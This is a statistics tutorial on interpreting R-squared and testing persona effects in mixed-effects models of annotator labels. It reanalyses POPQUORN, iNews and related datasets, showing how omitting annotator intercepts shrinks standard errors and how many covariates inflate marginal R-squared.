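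The residual does not change because every rating of a post has the same topic, so topic cannot explain why two people rate one post differently. Hu and Collier make the same point, writing that content features take over variance "previously attributed to random effects" without improving the overall prediction. Topic still helps predict ratings of a post that nobody has rated, because that post's intercept is unknown. The true contribution of topic may be somewhat larger than 0.065, because the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro assigned the topics, and any mistakes would leave topic differences in the item intercepts. The outlet, one of 20 news organisations, adds only 0.014.

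Adding calibration, meaning each annotator's answers to the three standard texts that everyone rated, by contrast raises both marginal and conditional R-squared by about 0.04, and the residual falls to match. These answers vary between annotators, not posts, and the models have no annotator intercepts, so any baseline differences that the persona covariates miss stay in the residual until a new covariate explains them. If the models had included annotator intercepts, the calibration answers would have explained variance otherwise attributed to those intercepts. Hu and Collier's results are consistent with this. With annotator intercepts in the model, adding outlet, topic and calibration to the persona covariates raises conditional R-squared only from 0.377 to 0.383.

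A rise in marginal R-squared can mean that the model predicts the existing ratings better, or only that a covariate now explains variance that a random intercept used to capture. Comparing the models' conditional R-squared values usually shows which.

### Common misreadings

**Conditional R-squared overstates accuracy on new people.** The 0.317 for iNews assumes that annotators' baselines are known. For someone who has not rated anything, the model has to assume an average baseline, which removes the 0.186 due to annotators. At most 0.131 remains if other people have rated the post, and nothing remains if the post is also new. Even for familiar people and posts, 0.317 is optimistic, because the formula assumes every intercept is known exactly. With five ratings of a post, and everything else treated as known, shrinkage keeps only about half of the post's deviation: 5 × 0.131/(5 × 0.131 +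 0.683) = 0.49.

A conditional R-squared of 0.317 means that the model explains about 32% of the variance in ratings, not that it predicts 32% of ratings correctly. It therefore can't be compared with the roughly 40% of ratings that Hu and Collier's best language models predicted exactly.

**When items also have an intercept, conditional minus marginal R-squared gives the share of all the random effects together, not the annotator share alone.** The documentation page *r2_nakagawa function*, for a widely used R implementation, says the subtraction gives the contribution of the random effects, which is correct but easy to misread. In the iNews model with both intercepts, the subtraction gives 0.317, although the annotator share is about 0.186. In the persona model it gives 0.134, and none of that is annotator share because the model has no annotator intercepts. The annotator share is the annotator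 variance divided by the total variance.

**R-squared values are not comparable between datasets with different item variety.** Suppose the 291 iNews annotators had rated a more varied set of posts, with five times the item variance, while their baselines and the residual variance stayed the same. If the original total variance is set to 1, the item variance is now 0.655 and the total is 1.524. Conditional R-squared rises from 0.317 to 0.55, and the annotator share falls from 0.186 to 0.12, although the annotators differ from each other as much as before. Any covariate describing the annotators would lose a third of its marginal R-squared for the same reason.

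This complicates Hu and Collier's statement that their persona covariates explain more variance than those in any earlier language dataset. The difference could come from better questions, from posts that vary less in arousal than the texts in other datasets, or from a more diverse group of annotators. To compare datasets, it is better to report the variances in rating points if the scales match. Another option is the ratio τ²/(τ² + σ²), which excludes item variance. It is 0.21 for iNews and would be the same with the more varied posts.

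**Equal R-squared values can have different causes.** Rights and Sterba constructed several examples with a conditional R-squared of 0.80, including one where a predictor accounted for all of the explained variance and the groups were identical, and another where the predictor had no effect and the groups had different baselines. They also constructed examples in which a predictor had a much steeper slope but the same marginal R-squared of 0.40, because the groups varied more, which increased the total variance. A small marginal R-squared for age can therefore accompany a large age coefficient.

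Nakagawa and colleagues also warn against judging a model's quality by its R-squared, and recommend checking its assumptions and its sensitivity to outliers. A linear model could have a respectable R-squared for the iNews sharing question even though it describes the lopsided answers badly.

### Random slopes

The 2013 formulas assume that every rating has the same random-effect variance. This fails when annotators have random slopes. If they differ in how they respond to political posts, they will disagree more about those posts than about others. For a feature with value x, the annotator variance is

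τ₀² + 2xτ₀₁ + x²τ₁²

where τ₀² is the intercept variance, τ₁² is the slope variance and τ₀₁ is the covariance between them. Johnson (2014), in *Extension of Nakagawa & Schielzeth's R2_GLMM to random slopes models*, calculates this for every row and uses the average in place of τ².

Suppose the intercept variance is 0.40, the slope variance is 0.50 and the covariance is 0.10. For non-political posts, x is 0 and the annotator variance is 0.40. For political posts, x is 1 and the variance is 0.40 + 2 × 0.10 + 0.50 = 1.10. Since 9.6% of iNews posts are political, the average is 0.904 × 0.40 + 0.096 × 1.10 = 0.47. The variance is almost three times as large for political posts, but these posts are so rare that they barely raise the average. The variance for political posts is therefore a better measure of how people differ over politics.

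Nakagawa and Schielzeth suggested fitting the model without random slopes and using its R-squared as an approximation. Johnson expects this to work well for marginal R-squared when the data are balanced. If one person contributes far more ratings than the others, leaving out random slopes can give that person too much influence over the average slope, and therefore over marginal R-squared. Conditional R-squared should rise when adding random slopes substantially improves the fit, because they reduce the residual variance.

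### Yes-or-no labels

In the formulas, σ² is usually replaced by a fixed value, which is π²/3 (about 3.29) for a logistic model and 1 for a probit model. If a logistic model of offensiveness labels has no covariates, an annotator variance of 1 and an item variance of 2 on the log-odds scale, its conditional R-squared is 3/(3 + 3.29) = 0.48.

This number describes a hypothetical continuous judgement that the annotator turns into yes or no. Nakagawa and colleagues also give a substitute for the residual variance, 1/(p(1 − p)), to approximate R-squared for the labels themselves, where p is the average probability of a yes. It is 4 when half of the labels are yes and grows as yes becomes rarer. If annotators flag 10% of comments, it is 11.1, and the same model has a conditional R-squared of 3/(3 + 11.1) = 0.21.

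The choice more than halves the result in this example. The difference is smaller in Nakagawa and colleagues' simulated dataset of beetle colours, where both colours are common: 0.32 with π²/3 and 0.27 with 1/(p(1 − p)). They write at one point that 1/(p(1 − p)) gives larger values, but their example shows the reverse. Debian's manual page *r2_nakagawa.Rd* lists the theoretical variance, which is π²/3 for a logistic model, as the default for binomial models and 1/(p(1 − p)) as an option. Papers on offensive language should report which they used, particularly when few comments are offensive.

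### Explained variance at the level of annotators

Marginal R-squared divides by the total variance, which includes differences between posts and the residual. A persona covariate such as age cannot explain either of these, because it is the same on all of a person's rows. A more direct measure of how well covariates predict baselines divides by the variance between annotators only:

R² between annotators = V_f / (V_f + τ²)

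if all the covariates describe annotators. In the age example, this is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.41) = 0.18, although marginal R-squared is only 0.04. Age explains almost a fifth of the differences in baselines, but those differences are a small part of what makes ratings vary.

Rights and Sterba developed a full set of such measures, which split explained variance into a part within groups and a part between them. They recommend reading these alongside the totals. In one of their examples, they reanalysed the mathematics scores of 519 students in 23 schools, using homework time and parents' education as predictors. The school-level predictors explained 47% of the variance between schools but only 11% of the total variance, because only 23% of the total was between schools.

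Their formulas are for students nested in schools, where each student belongs to one school. Rights and Sterba (2022) extend them to three or more nested levels, and Shaw, Rights and colleagues (2023) provide a tutorial for the R package `r2mlm`, which implements them. Annotation data are crossed, not nested. Luo and Kwok (2010) studied how the estimated variances in crossed models change when predictors are added, and adapted an R-squared measure to these models. The between-annotator formula above also works for a crossed design as long as the model has both intercepts and all the covariates describe annotators. If the model also includes topic, its contribution has to be removed from V_f first.

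### Shares for individual covariates

When covariates such as age and personality are correlated, there is no single answer to how much of marginal R-squared is due to each. *partR2* (Stoffel, Nakagawa and Schielzeth, 2021) presents an R package that calculates two answers. Part R-squared is the drop in explained variance, as a share of total variance, when a covariate is removed from the model. It measures the variance that only that covariate can explain. Inclusive R-squared measures all the variance the covariate could explain, including what it shares with the others. It is the squared correlation between the covariate and the model's fixed-effect predictions, multiplied by marginal R-squared.

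Suppose that age and television viewing have a correlation of 0.8, and that an increase of one standard deviation in either raises the expected rating by 0.2. Then V_f = 0.2² + 0.2² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.144. Without television, the age coefficient rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, because age now stands in for viewing habits, and V_f is 0.36² = 0.130. Television uniquely explains only the difference of 0.014. With a total variance of 2.40, the results are:

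| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Marginal R-squared, both covariates | 0.060 |
| Part R-squared, each covariate | 0.006 |
| Inclusive R-squared, each covariate | 0.054 |

The part values add up to a fifth of marginal R-squared, and the inclusive values add up to almost twice marginal R-squared. A researcher who saw only the part values might discard both covariates as unimportant. Stoffel and colleagues found this pattern in data on grasshopper colours, where three climate measurements each had a low part R-squared because they were correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher. The package can remove several covariates together, which makes more sense for questions such as how much all the personality scores contribute.

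Stoffel and colleagues' package also calculates confidence intervals by simulating new data from the fitted model many times and recalculating R-squared each time. Part R-squared can be slightly negative in these simulations because removing a covariate changes the estimated random-effect variances. The package sets negative values to zero by default. Stoffel and colleagues treat the negative values as a reminder not to overinterpret small differences.

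### Why many covariates inflate marginal R-squared

Errors in the estimated coefficients add to V_f. Even if age had no effect, its estimated coefficient would not be exactly zero, so the predictions would vary a little with age. On average, the square of an estimated coefficient is too large by the square of its standard error. This excess is negligible for one covariate and 291 people, but it accumulates as covariates are added.

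Suppose someone gave each of the 291 iNews annotators 47 random scores and used them as covariates. By chance, these would explain about 47/290, or 16%, of the variance in the annotators' mean ratings. That variance is about 0.20 of the total, with 0.186 coming from baselines and 0.683/50 = 0.014 from the residual, which doesn't average out completely over fifty ratings. Marginal R-squared would therefore be about 0.16 × 0.20 = 0.03. If each covariate were instead a category with five possible answers, there would be 188 coefficients, four per covariate, and marginal R-squared would be about 0.13.

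REML corrects the annotator variance but not V_f, so it does not solve this. Stoffel and colleagues warn that the fixed-effect variance may be too high when there are many predictors relative to data points. For a covariate that describes annotators, the relevant count is the number of annotators.

Piepho (2023), in *An adjusted coefficient of determination (R2) for generalized linear mixed models*, proposes a new R-squared that corrects this bias and accounts for the correlation between ratings. It doesn't require a second model for comparison, and it had minimal bias in his simulation. The R Documentation page of the same title describes `R2_glmm`, a function in the package `predictmeans` that applies the method to lme4 models. The function reports values for the fixed effects, for all random effects together and for each random effect separately, so it gives the item and annotator shares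 without subtraction.

Published results sometimes show signs of the bias. Adding persona covariates to a model that already has annotator intercepts should move variance from the intercepts to the fixed part and leave conditional R-squared about the same, just as adding topic did for the item intercepts. In iNews, conditional R-squared rises from 0.317 to 0.377. The covariates are constant across each person's ratings, so they cannot have explained any of the residual, and the rise most likely comes from an inflated V_f.

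## Testing whether a persona trait affects the labels

Suppose Ann, who is 68, and Dev, who is 24, each rate fifty posts, and Ann's ratings average two points higher. These hundred ratings are plenty to show that Ann and Dev have different baselines, but they are almost no evidence that age affects ratings, because any two people are likely to differ. Another fifty ratings from each would measure the gap more precisely, but the comparison would still involve only one older person and one younger one.

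The test of a persona covariate uses z, the coefficient divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. At the usual 5% level, the result is significant if z is above about 2 or below about −2. Chance error can arise, for example, if the older annotators in a study happen to have high baselines. A model without annotator intercepts assumes that every rating comes from a new person, in which case such chance differences would average out over thousands of ratings. Its standard error is therefore too small, and z is too far from zero.

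### The design effect

Suppose that a group of N annotators each give m ratings, and ignore differences between items. The variance of the group's mean rating is

τ²/N + σ²/(Nm)

because the residuals average out over all Nm ratings, but the baselines only over N people. A model without annotator intercepts lumps the two variances together and divides both by Nm. The correct variance divided by this smaller one is the design effect:

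(mτ² + σ²) / (τ² + σ²) = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The ICC here excludes item variance and equals τ²/(τ² + σ²). Standard errors are too small by a factor of the square root of the design effect. Researchers who randomise whole classes or clinics use the same formula, with the class or clinic in place of the annotator. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most ICCs in practice between 0 and 0.20.

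Arousal in iNews has an ICC of 0.21, so with fifty ratings per annotator the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.21 = 11.3. If a model included persona covariates but no annotator intercepts, its standard errors would be too small by a factor of about 3.4. One person's fifty ratings contain about as much information on the effect of age as single ratings from four or five different people.

Leaving out annotator intercepts understates the standard errors more when each person rates more items. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) describes five datasets of offensive or hateful language. One of them, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, has 109,349 ratings from 280 people, or about 390 each. If its ICC were also 0.21, standard errors calculated without the intercepts would be nine times too small. The Measuring Hate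 Speech Corpus has 90,174 ratings from 7,725 people, or about 12 each, and with the same ICC its standard errors would be 1.8 times too small.

Instead of an annotator intercept, one can use ordinary regression with cluster-robust standard errors, which Cameron and Miller (2015) recommend in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* when there are many clusters. These standard errors allow all the errors within a cluster to be correlated, and here a cluster is one person's ratings. A cruder check is to subtract each item's mean from its ratings, average what remains for each annotator, and run a regression with one row per person. For iNews, that regression would have 291 rows instead of about 15,000.

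### The POPQUORN reanalysis

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) recruited 262 people for the offensiveness part of POPQUORN, matching the US population by sex, age and race. Each person rated about fifty comments, giving 13,036 ratings of 1,500 comments. The model had a random intercept for each comment but none for annotators. Pei and Jurgens concluded that Black annotators found the same comments more offensive than every other racial group, that people over 60 gave higher ratings than middle-aged people, and that non-binary annotators gave lower ratings than men and women. They found no significant differences between men and women or across levels of education.

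Maurer and colleagues fitted the same predictors with and without an annotator intercept. These are some of the results:

| Group | Coefficient without → with | Standard error without → with | p-value without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −0.021 → −0.015 | 0.020 → 0.072 | 0.30 → 0.84 |
| Non-binary | −0.235 → −0.229 | 0.060 → 0.215 | 0.0001 → 0.29 |
| Black | 0.183 → 0.187 | 0.045 → 0.160 | 0.00004 → 0.24 |
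| Hispanic or Latino | −0.406 → −0.397 | 0.078 → 0.279 | 0.0000002 → 0.16 |
| Aged 25–29 | −0.300 → −0.297 | 0.045 → 0.159 | below 0.0000001 → 0.06 |
| Aged 60–64 | 0.196 → 0.190 | 0.051 → 0.180 | 0.0001 → 0.29 |

The comparison groups are men, Asian annotators and people over 65. Adding annotator intercepts reduces the number of significant persona coefficients from 14 of 16 to none, because the standard errors all grow by a factor of about 3.6 while the coefficients barely change. The coefficients are stable because every annotator rated about the same number of comments, so both models compare nearly the same group averages.

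We can use that factor to work out how much the annotators' baselines differed. Squaring the unrounded ratio of 3.56 gives a design effect of 12.7, and solving 1 + 49 × ICC = 12.7 gives an ICC of about 0.24. This is close to the 0.21 for arousal in iNews, although the two groups of annotators answered very different questions.

The Hispanic coefficient is the most misleading. The version of POPQUORN that Alipour and colleagues used has no Hispanic group, and its percentages work out to about 19 Asian and 32 Black annotators. The standard errors imply that the full data had only five or six Hispanic annotators, but their 300 or so ratings were enough to produce a p-value of 0.0000002.

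Leaving out annotator intercepts was common. Maurer and colleagues list three earlier regression analyses of harmful language, including this one, and none had them. Pei and Jurgens also used only item intercepts to model politeness ratings from 506 people, who each rated fifty emails. If the ICC was similar there, their z values also need to be divided by about 3.6. Black annotators rated emails as more polite than Asian annotators did, but the z value for that difference would fall from 6.1 to 1.7 and no longer be significant. People with college degrees rated emails as less polite than people with high school diplomas did, and that difference would remain significant, with its z value going from −9.4 to −2.6. Politeness may have a different ICC, so only refitting the model would settle this.

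In another dataset, some persona effects remained significant after annotator intercepts were added. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, compared two models of whether annotators labelled tweets as sexist. They started with 725 annotators, nearly three times as many as POPQUORN had. In an ordinary logistic regression, all nine persona coefficients they report were significant. After they added intercepts for tweets and annotators, gender and age lost significance. Latino annotators, those with only a high school education and those living in Africa were still significantly less likely to label a tweet sexist than the white, bachelor's-educated and European comparison groups, respectively.

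The coefficient for living in Africa also moved further from zero, from −0.73 to −2.87, mostly because the scale changed. A logistic model fixes the residual variance, so coefficients tend to grow in magnitude when random intercepts absorb variation that the simpler model left unexplained.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

A trait may still affect the labels even if its coefficient loses significance. The POPQUORN coefficient for Black annotators is about 0.19 with the annotator intercept, and that is still the best estimate. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.187 ± 1.96 × 0.160, which runs from −0.13 to 0.50. The data are compatible with no difference between Black and Asian annotators, or with a difference of half a point on a five-point scale.

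For women compared with men, the interval runs from −0.16 to 0.13, so any average difference is probably less than a sixth of a point. Neither the gender result nor the race result is significant, but the gender result is decent evidence that the difference is small. The race result mostly shows that POPQUORN had too few Asian and Black annotators to measure a difference.

### Testing coefficients singly or jointly

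A trait with several categories can be tested one coefficient at a time or as a whole. The result for a single coefficient depends on the choice of comparison group. Pei and Jurgens compared each age group with the youngest, and the coefficient for annotators in their early forties was −0.04 and not significant (p = 0.39). Maurer and colleagues compared each group with people over 65, and in their model without annotator intercepts, the same annotators had a coefficient of −0.15 (p = 0.0006).

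Testing many traits one at a time also produces false positives. If none of the 16 POPQUORN traits had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 56% chance that at least one came out significant at the 5% level. *P1SCO* (Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello, 2026) had 543 people label the social meaning of online comments, such as support or conflict. It fitted a separate model for each of 12 labels and tested coefficients at the 5% level. Each model had at least a dozen coefficients describing annotators, so about seven of these would be significant by chance if no trait mattered and the paper made no correction for multiple tests.

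Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a conclusion even when the model includes annotator intercepts. In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024), an effect of gender was significant before the correction but not after it. Another predictor had a significant effect at its "high" level but not at its "very high" level, although both effects pointed the same way. Testing all levels of that predictor together would have given a single result.

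To test age as a whole in POPQUORN, fit the model with and without all nine age coefficients, keeping the annotator intercepts in both:

```
with_age <- lmer(rating ~ gender + race + education + age +
                   (1 | item) + (1 | annotator), REML = FALSE)
without_age <- lmer(rating ~ gender + race + education +
                   (1 | item) + (1 | annotator), REML = FALSE)
anova(without_age, with_age)
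```

The `anova` function doubles the difference between the two log-likelihoods and compares it with a chi-squared distribution, here with nine degrees of freedom. The doubled difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 16.9. The choice of comparison group doesn't affect the result, and age needs only one test instead of nine.

The published POPQUORN tables are enough for a rough version of this test. The two papers used different comparison groups, so we can combine their standard errors to work out how uncertain each age group's own average is. Assuming age is unrelated to the other traits, the test statistic is about 13 with annotator intercepts included, which is not significant (p = 0.16).

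However, most of that 13 comes from a single contrast. By the same rough calculation, annotators aged 60 and over rated comments about 0.27 points higher than younger annotators did (standard error about 0.095, z = 2.9). A planned comparison at 60 would probably have been significant even with annotator intercepts. But the cutoff of 60 came from looking at the results, and there are nine possible cutoffs between ten age groups. Multiplying the p-value of 0.004 by nine to allow for this gives about 0.03, so the age finding is weaker than Pei and Jurgens reported but worth testing again.

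A joint test is the better default when there is no specific prediction, but it can miss an effect like this one because its statistical power is spread over every possible difference between the groups. For an ordered trait such as age, a contrast or linear trend chosen in advance has a better chance of detecting a real effect.

### How many annotators a test needs

The standard errors for women and men, who made up about half of the annotators each, imply an annotator variance of about 0.32 and a residual variance of about 1.02. A 5% test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference that is 2.8 times its standard error. To detect a difference of 0.3 points between two equally large groups, the number of annotators needed in each is therefore

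2 × (2.8/0.3)² × (0.32 + 1.02/m)

| Ratings per annotator | Annotators per group | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 468 |
| 10 | 74 | 1,480 |
| 50 | 60 | 6,000 |
| 200 | 57 | 22,800 |
| Unlimited | 56 | – |

The calculation treats item differences as known, which is optimistic if each item has only a few ratings. Detecting a difference of 0.15 points would require four times as many annotators.

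More ratings per person reduce the second term in the brackets but not the first. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, calculate the resulting minimum number of clusters by multiplying the number of independent observations needed by the ICC. Here the minimum is 234 × 0.24, or about 56 annotators per group. With fewer annotators, no number of ratings per person is enough. Small teams have too few annotators to test most traits. According to *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, a study with five clusters in each group cannot reach 80% power for a difference of half a standard deviation if the ICC is above 0.079, however large the clusters are.

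A project testing for trait effects should therefore recruit more people and give each of them fewer items. Going from fifty ratings per person to ten requires only 14 more people in each group and reduces the total number of ratings by three-quarters. However, ten ratings give a much less precise estimate of each person's baseline.

Comparing small groups requires many more annotators in total. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points between Black and Asian annotators requires reducing the standard error from 0.160 to 0.107. With POPQUORN's racial composition, that would take almost 600 annotators, and a comparison of Hispanic and Asian annotators would take almost 1,800. A sample that matches the population is useful for estimating population averages, but comparing minorities with one takes far more annotators than recruiting about 60 people from each group.

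### Persona effects in four datasets

The main analysis by Maurer and colleagues covers larger datasets than POPQUORN and includes annotator intercepts throughout. They fitted Bayesian models with a prior (an assumption about which coefficients are plausible) that pulls weak coefficients towards zero. This is meant to guard against false positives among hundreds of predictors. They counted an effect as surviving if zero fell outside its 90% credible interval, the range that has a 90% probability of containing the coefficient under the model.

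| Dataset | Annotators | Coefficients per model | Surviving persona main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN (offensiveness) | 262 | 455 | None |
| MHS (hate speech) | 1,385 | 677 | None |
| D3CODE (toxicity) | 4,309, in two halves | 816 | Care, in both halves |
| CTDP (offensiveness) | 10,958; models used about 16% of the data | 1,652 | Two attitudes to the comment, in all three subsets |

No main effects survived in MHS, the filtered version of the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus. This is more informative than the same result in POPQUORN because MHS has five times as many annotators. But the strict prior and the many competing predictors could together still hide a modest effect, and Maurer and colleagues describe their approach as conservative. Some traits also mattered only in combination with each other or with features of the comment, which a main effect does not capture.

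D3CODE contains ratings by people from many countries, who also completed a questionnaire about their moral values. One of these values is care, which is how important someone thinks it is to protect vulnerable people from harm. Maurer and colleagues split the annotators into two halves at random, and care was the only persona trait whose main effect appeared in both. The main effects of age, gender and country did not, although each half had over 2,000 people. The care effect is therefore unlikely to be an accident of who took part, but it could still depend on the particular comments, since both halves rated the same ones.

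In CTDP, a collection of social media comments, annotators gave lower ratings to comments they were fine with seeing and higher ratings to comments they thought should be removed. The same person's attitudes differ from comment to comment, so they are not persona traits in the sense that age or care is. Saying that a comment should be removed is also close to saying that it is offensive. The result is therefore poor evidence that a questionnaire completed once per person would predict that person's labels.

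## Measuring how much of the difference between annotators persona traits explain

A trait can have a real effect on ratings but hardly help to predict any particular annotator's ratings. With enough people, for example, a test would detect a gap of a twentieth of a point between men and women, which is too small to be much use for prediction. Anyone deciding whether a persona questionnaire is worth using needs to know what share of the variance the traits explain, and that share depends heavily on which variance is the denominator.

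### Ten datasets and one election

Most early studies tested traits one at a time. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) instead measured how much of the variation in labels all the recorded traits explain together. For each of ten sets of labels, they fitted a linear model with persona covariates and an intercept for each item, but no annotator intercept. The share of variance attributed to items here is the conditional R-squared minus the marginal R-squared.

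| Labels | Traits recorded | Marginal R² | Item share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTDP, toxicity | Demographics, attitudes, habits | 0.106 | 0.243 |
| Social-Chem-101, social acceptability | Demographics | 0.097 | 0.335 |
| EPIC, irony | Demographics | 0.091 | 0.198 |
| annWithAttitudes, toxicity | Demographics, attitudes | 0.045 | 0.566 |
| Diaz and colleagues, sentiment | Demographics, attitudes | 0.036 | 0.293 |
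| Social Bias Inference Corpus, social bias | Demographics | 0.031 | 0.727 |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | Demographics | 0.029 | 0.290 |
| NLPositionality, toxicity | Demographics | 0.017 | 0.415 |
| POPQUORN, politeness | Demographics | 0.014 | 0.440 |
| NLPositionality, social acceptability | Demographics | 0.005 | 0.508 |

The paper's text gives the range of marginal R-squared as 1.4% to 10.6%, but the lowest value in its table is 0.005, or 0.5%. Longer questionnaires did not reliably produce higher values. CTDP has the most traits and the highest value, but Social-Chem-101 and EPIC come close with demographics alone. Both have much higher values than two datasets that also recorded attitudes.

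For comparison, Hu and Collier ran a similar regression on the presidential vote in a 2012 US election survey. Demographics, attitudes and habits explained 0.719 of the variance among 2,728 respondents. They suggest that polarisation has made votes easy to predict, whereas judging a hateful tweet depends more on personal interpretation.

That is probably true, but the two kinds of data also differ in a way that exaggerates the contrast. The survey analysis has only one question, so no variance comes from differences between items, and a person's baseline is the same as their reaction to that question. Suppose the survey had asked everyone to rate fifty politicians, half from each party. Democrats would rate the Democrats highly and the Republicans poorly, Republicans would do the reverse, and both groups might have the same average. Party would then explain almost none of the variance as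 a main effect, although it would still affect individual ratings as much as before.

### What similar coefficients justify

Hu and Collier considered adding annotator intercepts but decided against it because "the fixed effect estimates are very similar" with and without them. This is a reasonable argument for the marginal R-squared values, because V_f, the variance of the fixed-effect predictions, depends only on the covariates and their coefficients. If the coefficients barely change, V_f barely changes either.

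Finding similar coefficients with and without annotator intercepts doesn't justify the claim that persona variables significantly explain some of the variance. Significance depends on standard errors, and in POPQUORN those grew by a factor of about 3.6 once the model included annotator intercepts, while the coefficients hardly changed. Similar coefficients also don't show that the traits would explain as much in new people, because both models can overfit in the same way.

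The biggest drawback of leaving out annotator intercepts is that the model cannot show how much annotators differ. Hu and Collier describe between 25% and 70% of the variance as unexplained by either text or persona, and suggest that unmeasured traits and life experiences could account for it. Some of this variance may come from differences in annotators' baselines, which a better questionnaire could predict. The rest comes from personal reactions to particular items and momentary noise, which no main effect of a trait can explain.

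### The annotator share as a yardstick

A person's traits are the same on all of their rows, so the main effects of traits from any questionnaire can explain at most the annotator share of the variance, which is about 0.186 for arousal in iNews.

The persona traits in iNews have a marginal R-squared of 0.152, which seems modest when the maximum is 1. But if the maximum is 0.186, the traits seem to explain 0.152/0.186, or 82%, of the differences between annotators' baselines. Someone designing a similar dataset might conclude that they could learn almost as much about an annotator's baseline from a questionnaire as from the annotator's own ratings.

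The 82% is much too high, and the published results for iNews contain a clue to why.

### A rise in conditional R-squared that traits cannot cause

These are the relevant models for arousal:

| Model | Marginal R² | Conditional R² |
|---|---|---|
| Item and annotator intercepts | 0.000 | 0.317 |
| Persona and item intercepts | 0.152 | 0.286 |
| Persona, item and annotator intercepts | 0.139 | 0.377 |

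With annotator intercepts already in the model, traits should only move variance into the fixed part, yet conditional R-squared rises from 0.317 to 0.377.

An annotator intercept can already represent any constant difference between people, whatever the cause, so the rise does not necessarily mean that the questionnaire traits supply information the intercepts lack.

More likely, the model has too many coefficients for 291 people. By chance, some combination of the 47 traits will match these annotators' baselines better than it would match other people's. REML corrects the annotator variance for this but doesn't correct V_f, so the two add up to more than the original annotator variance.

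We can estimate the size of the excess by assuming that the residual variance is the same in both models with annotator intercepts. The residual share is 0.683 without traits and 1 − 0.377 = 0.623 with them. If the residual itself has not changed, the total must have grown by a factor of 0.683/0.623 = 1.096. Multiplying every share in the larger model by 1.096 puts both models on the same scale:

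| Component | Without traits | With traits, published shares | With traits, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona traits (V_f) | 0 | 0.139 | 0.152 |
| Items and annotators | 0.317 | 0.238 | 0.261 |
| Residual | 0.683 | 0.623 | 0.683 |
| Total | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.096 |

The rescaled V_f is 0.152, the same as in the model without annotator intercepts. So the persona predictions vary just as much in both models, and marginal R-squared fell from 0.152 to 0.139 only because the total variance grew.

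Items account for about 0.131 of the 0.261 in the second row, which leaves 0.130 for annotators. Adding the traits to the model reduced the annotator variance from 0.186 to 0.130, so the traits explain about 30% of the differences between annotators (0.056/0.186). The remaining 0.096 of V_f has no matching fall in variance elsewhere and is probably overfitting.

The between-annotator formula V_f / (V_f + τ²) also has this problem. It gives 0.152/(0.152 + 0.130), or 54%, because the inflated V_f is in both the numerator and the denominator. When there are many traits, the fall in annotator variance is a better guide, provided both variances are REML estimates.

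### How many coefficients would produce the excess

If overfitting caused the excess, its size should be consistent with the number of coefficients. Each coefficient adds, on average, the unexplained variance of the annotators' mean ratings divided by 290, one less than the number of annotators. That unexplained variance is 0.144, the sum of 0.130 from baselines and 0.683/50 = 0.014 from averaging only fifty ratings. One coefficient therefore adds about 0.0005, so overfitting would need about 194 coefficients to produce an excess of 0.096.

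If each of the 47 traits were a category with five possible answers, the model would have 188 coefficients, which is very close. If each trait were entered as a single number, the model would have only 47 coefficients, overfitting would account for just 0.023 of the excess, and something else would have to explain the rest.

One possible explanation is a difference in the data. Persona answers in iNews include gaps such as "DATA EXPIRED". If the software dropped those annotators from the persona model, the two models describe slightly different groups of people, and their residual variances need not match. Using the published shares without rescaling leaves 0.238 − 0.131 = 0.107 for annotators, so the traits would explain 42% of the annotator variance, which is more than 30% but about half of 82%.

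The other assumptions affect the estimate less. Rounding in the published figures moves it by about one percentage point. Using 0.145 as the item share, a value based on Krippendorff's alpha, raises the estimate from 30% to 33%, because the same fall of 0.056 is divided by a smaller original annotator variance.

Sampling error is a bigger concern. Fitting 188 coefficients leaves the equivalent of only about a hundred people for estimating the annotator variance that the traits don't explain. A rough 95% interval for the explained share runs from about 10% to 45%. The data therefore rule out 82%, but don't distinguish well between a questionnaire that explains 10% of the differences and one that explains 40%.

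Published R-squared values rarely come with confidence intervals. *A Geometric Perspective for Marginal R2* (Qin, Mizuno and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of marginal R-squared that has them, along with an R package, `quasiR2`. The theory assumes many independent clusters, but annotators who rate the same posts are not fully independent.

### Four checks for anyone with the data

The first check is to count the coefficients. In lme4, this takes one line for a fitted model called `model`:

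```
length(fixef(model)) - 1
```

The result should be small compared with the number of annotators, not the number of ratings.

The second check is to refit the model by ordinary maximum likelihood (`REML = FALSE`). This method does not adjust for the number of coefficients, so overfitting lowers its estimate of annotator variance by about as much as it raises V_f. If the explanation above is right, the annotator variance in iNews should drop from 0.130 to about 0.03 and conditional R-squared should return to about 0.317. That annotator variance would be far too small, so the lower R-squared would not make this the better model. *Coefficients of Determination for Mixed-Effects Models* (2020) reports that the two methods generally gave very similar R-squared values in its simulations, but those models had a single covariate. A large gap between the R-squared values from the two methods is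 a warning that a model has too many covariates.

The third check is to shuffle the personas. Each annotator's full set of questionnaire answers goes to another randomly chosen annotator, while the ratings stay where they are. Repeating the shuffle and refitting the model many times shows how much variance the traits explain by chance. Each person's answers have to move together, because shuffling trait values separately on each of the 15,000 rows would treat every rating as coming from a new person and greatly understate the variance explained by chance.

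With 188 coefficients, shuffled personas should give a marginal R-squared of about 0.13 in the model without annotator intercepts. The real value of 0.152 is only 0.02 higher, but fewer than one in a hundred shuffles should reach it. The questionnaire therefore probably contains real information about annotators' baselines. The gap of 0.02 is smaller than the 0.056 estimated above because real personas explain some of the differences between annotators, which leaves less variation that the coefficients can fit by chance.

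The fourth check is to hold out annotators. The analyst fits the coefficients on some annotators' ratings and predicts the others' average ratings, adjusting for which posts they saw. Holding out random rows doesn't work, because most of Ann's ratings would stay in the training data and the coefficients could still fit her baseline.

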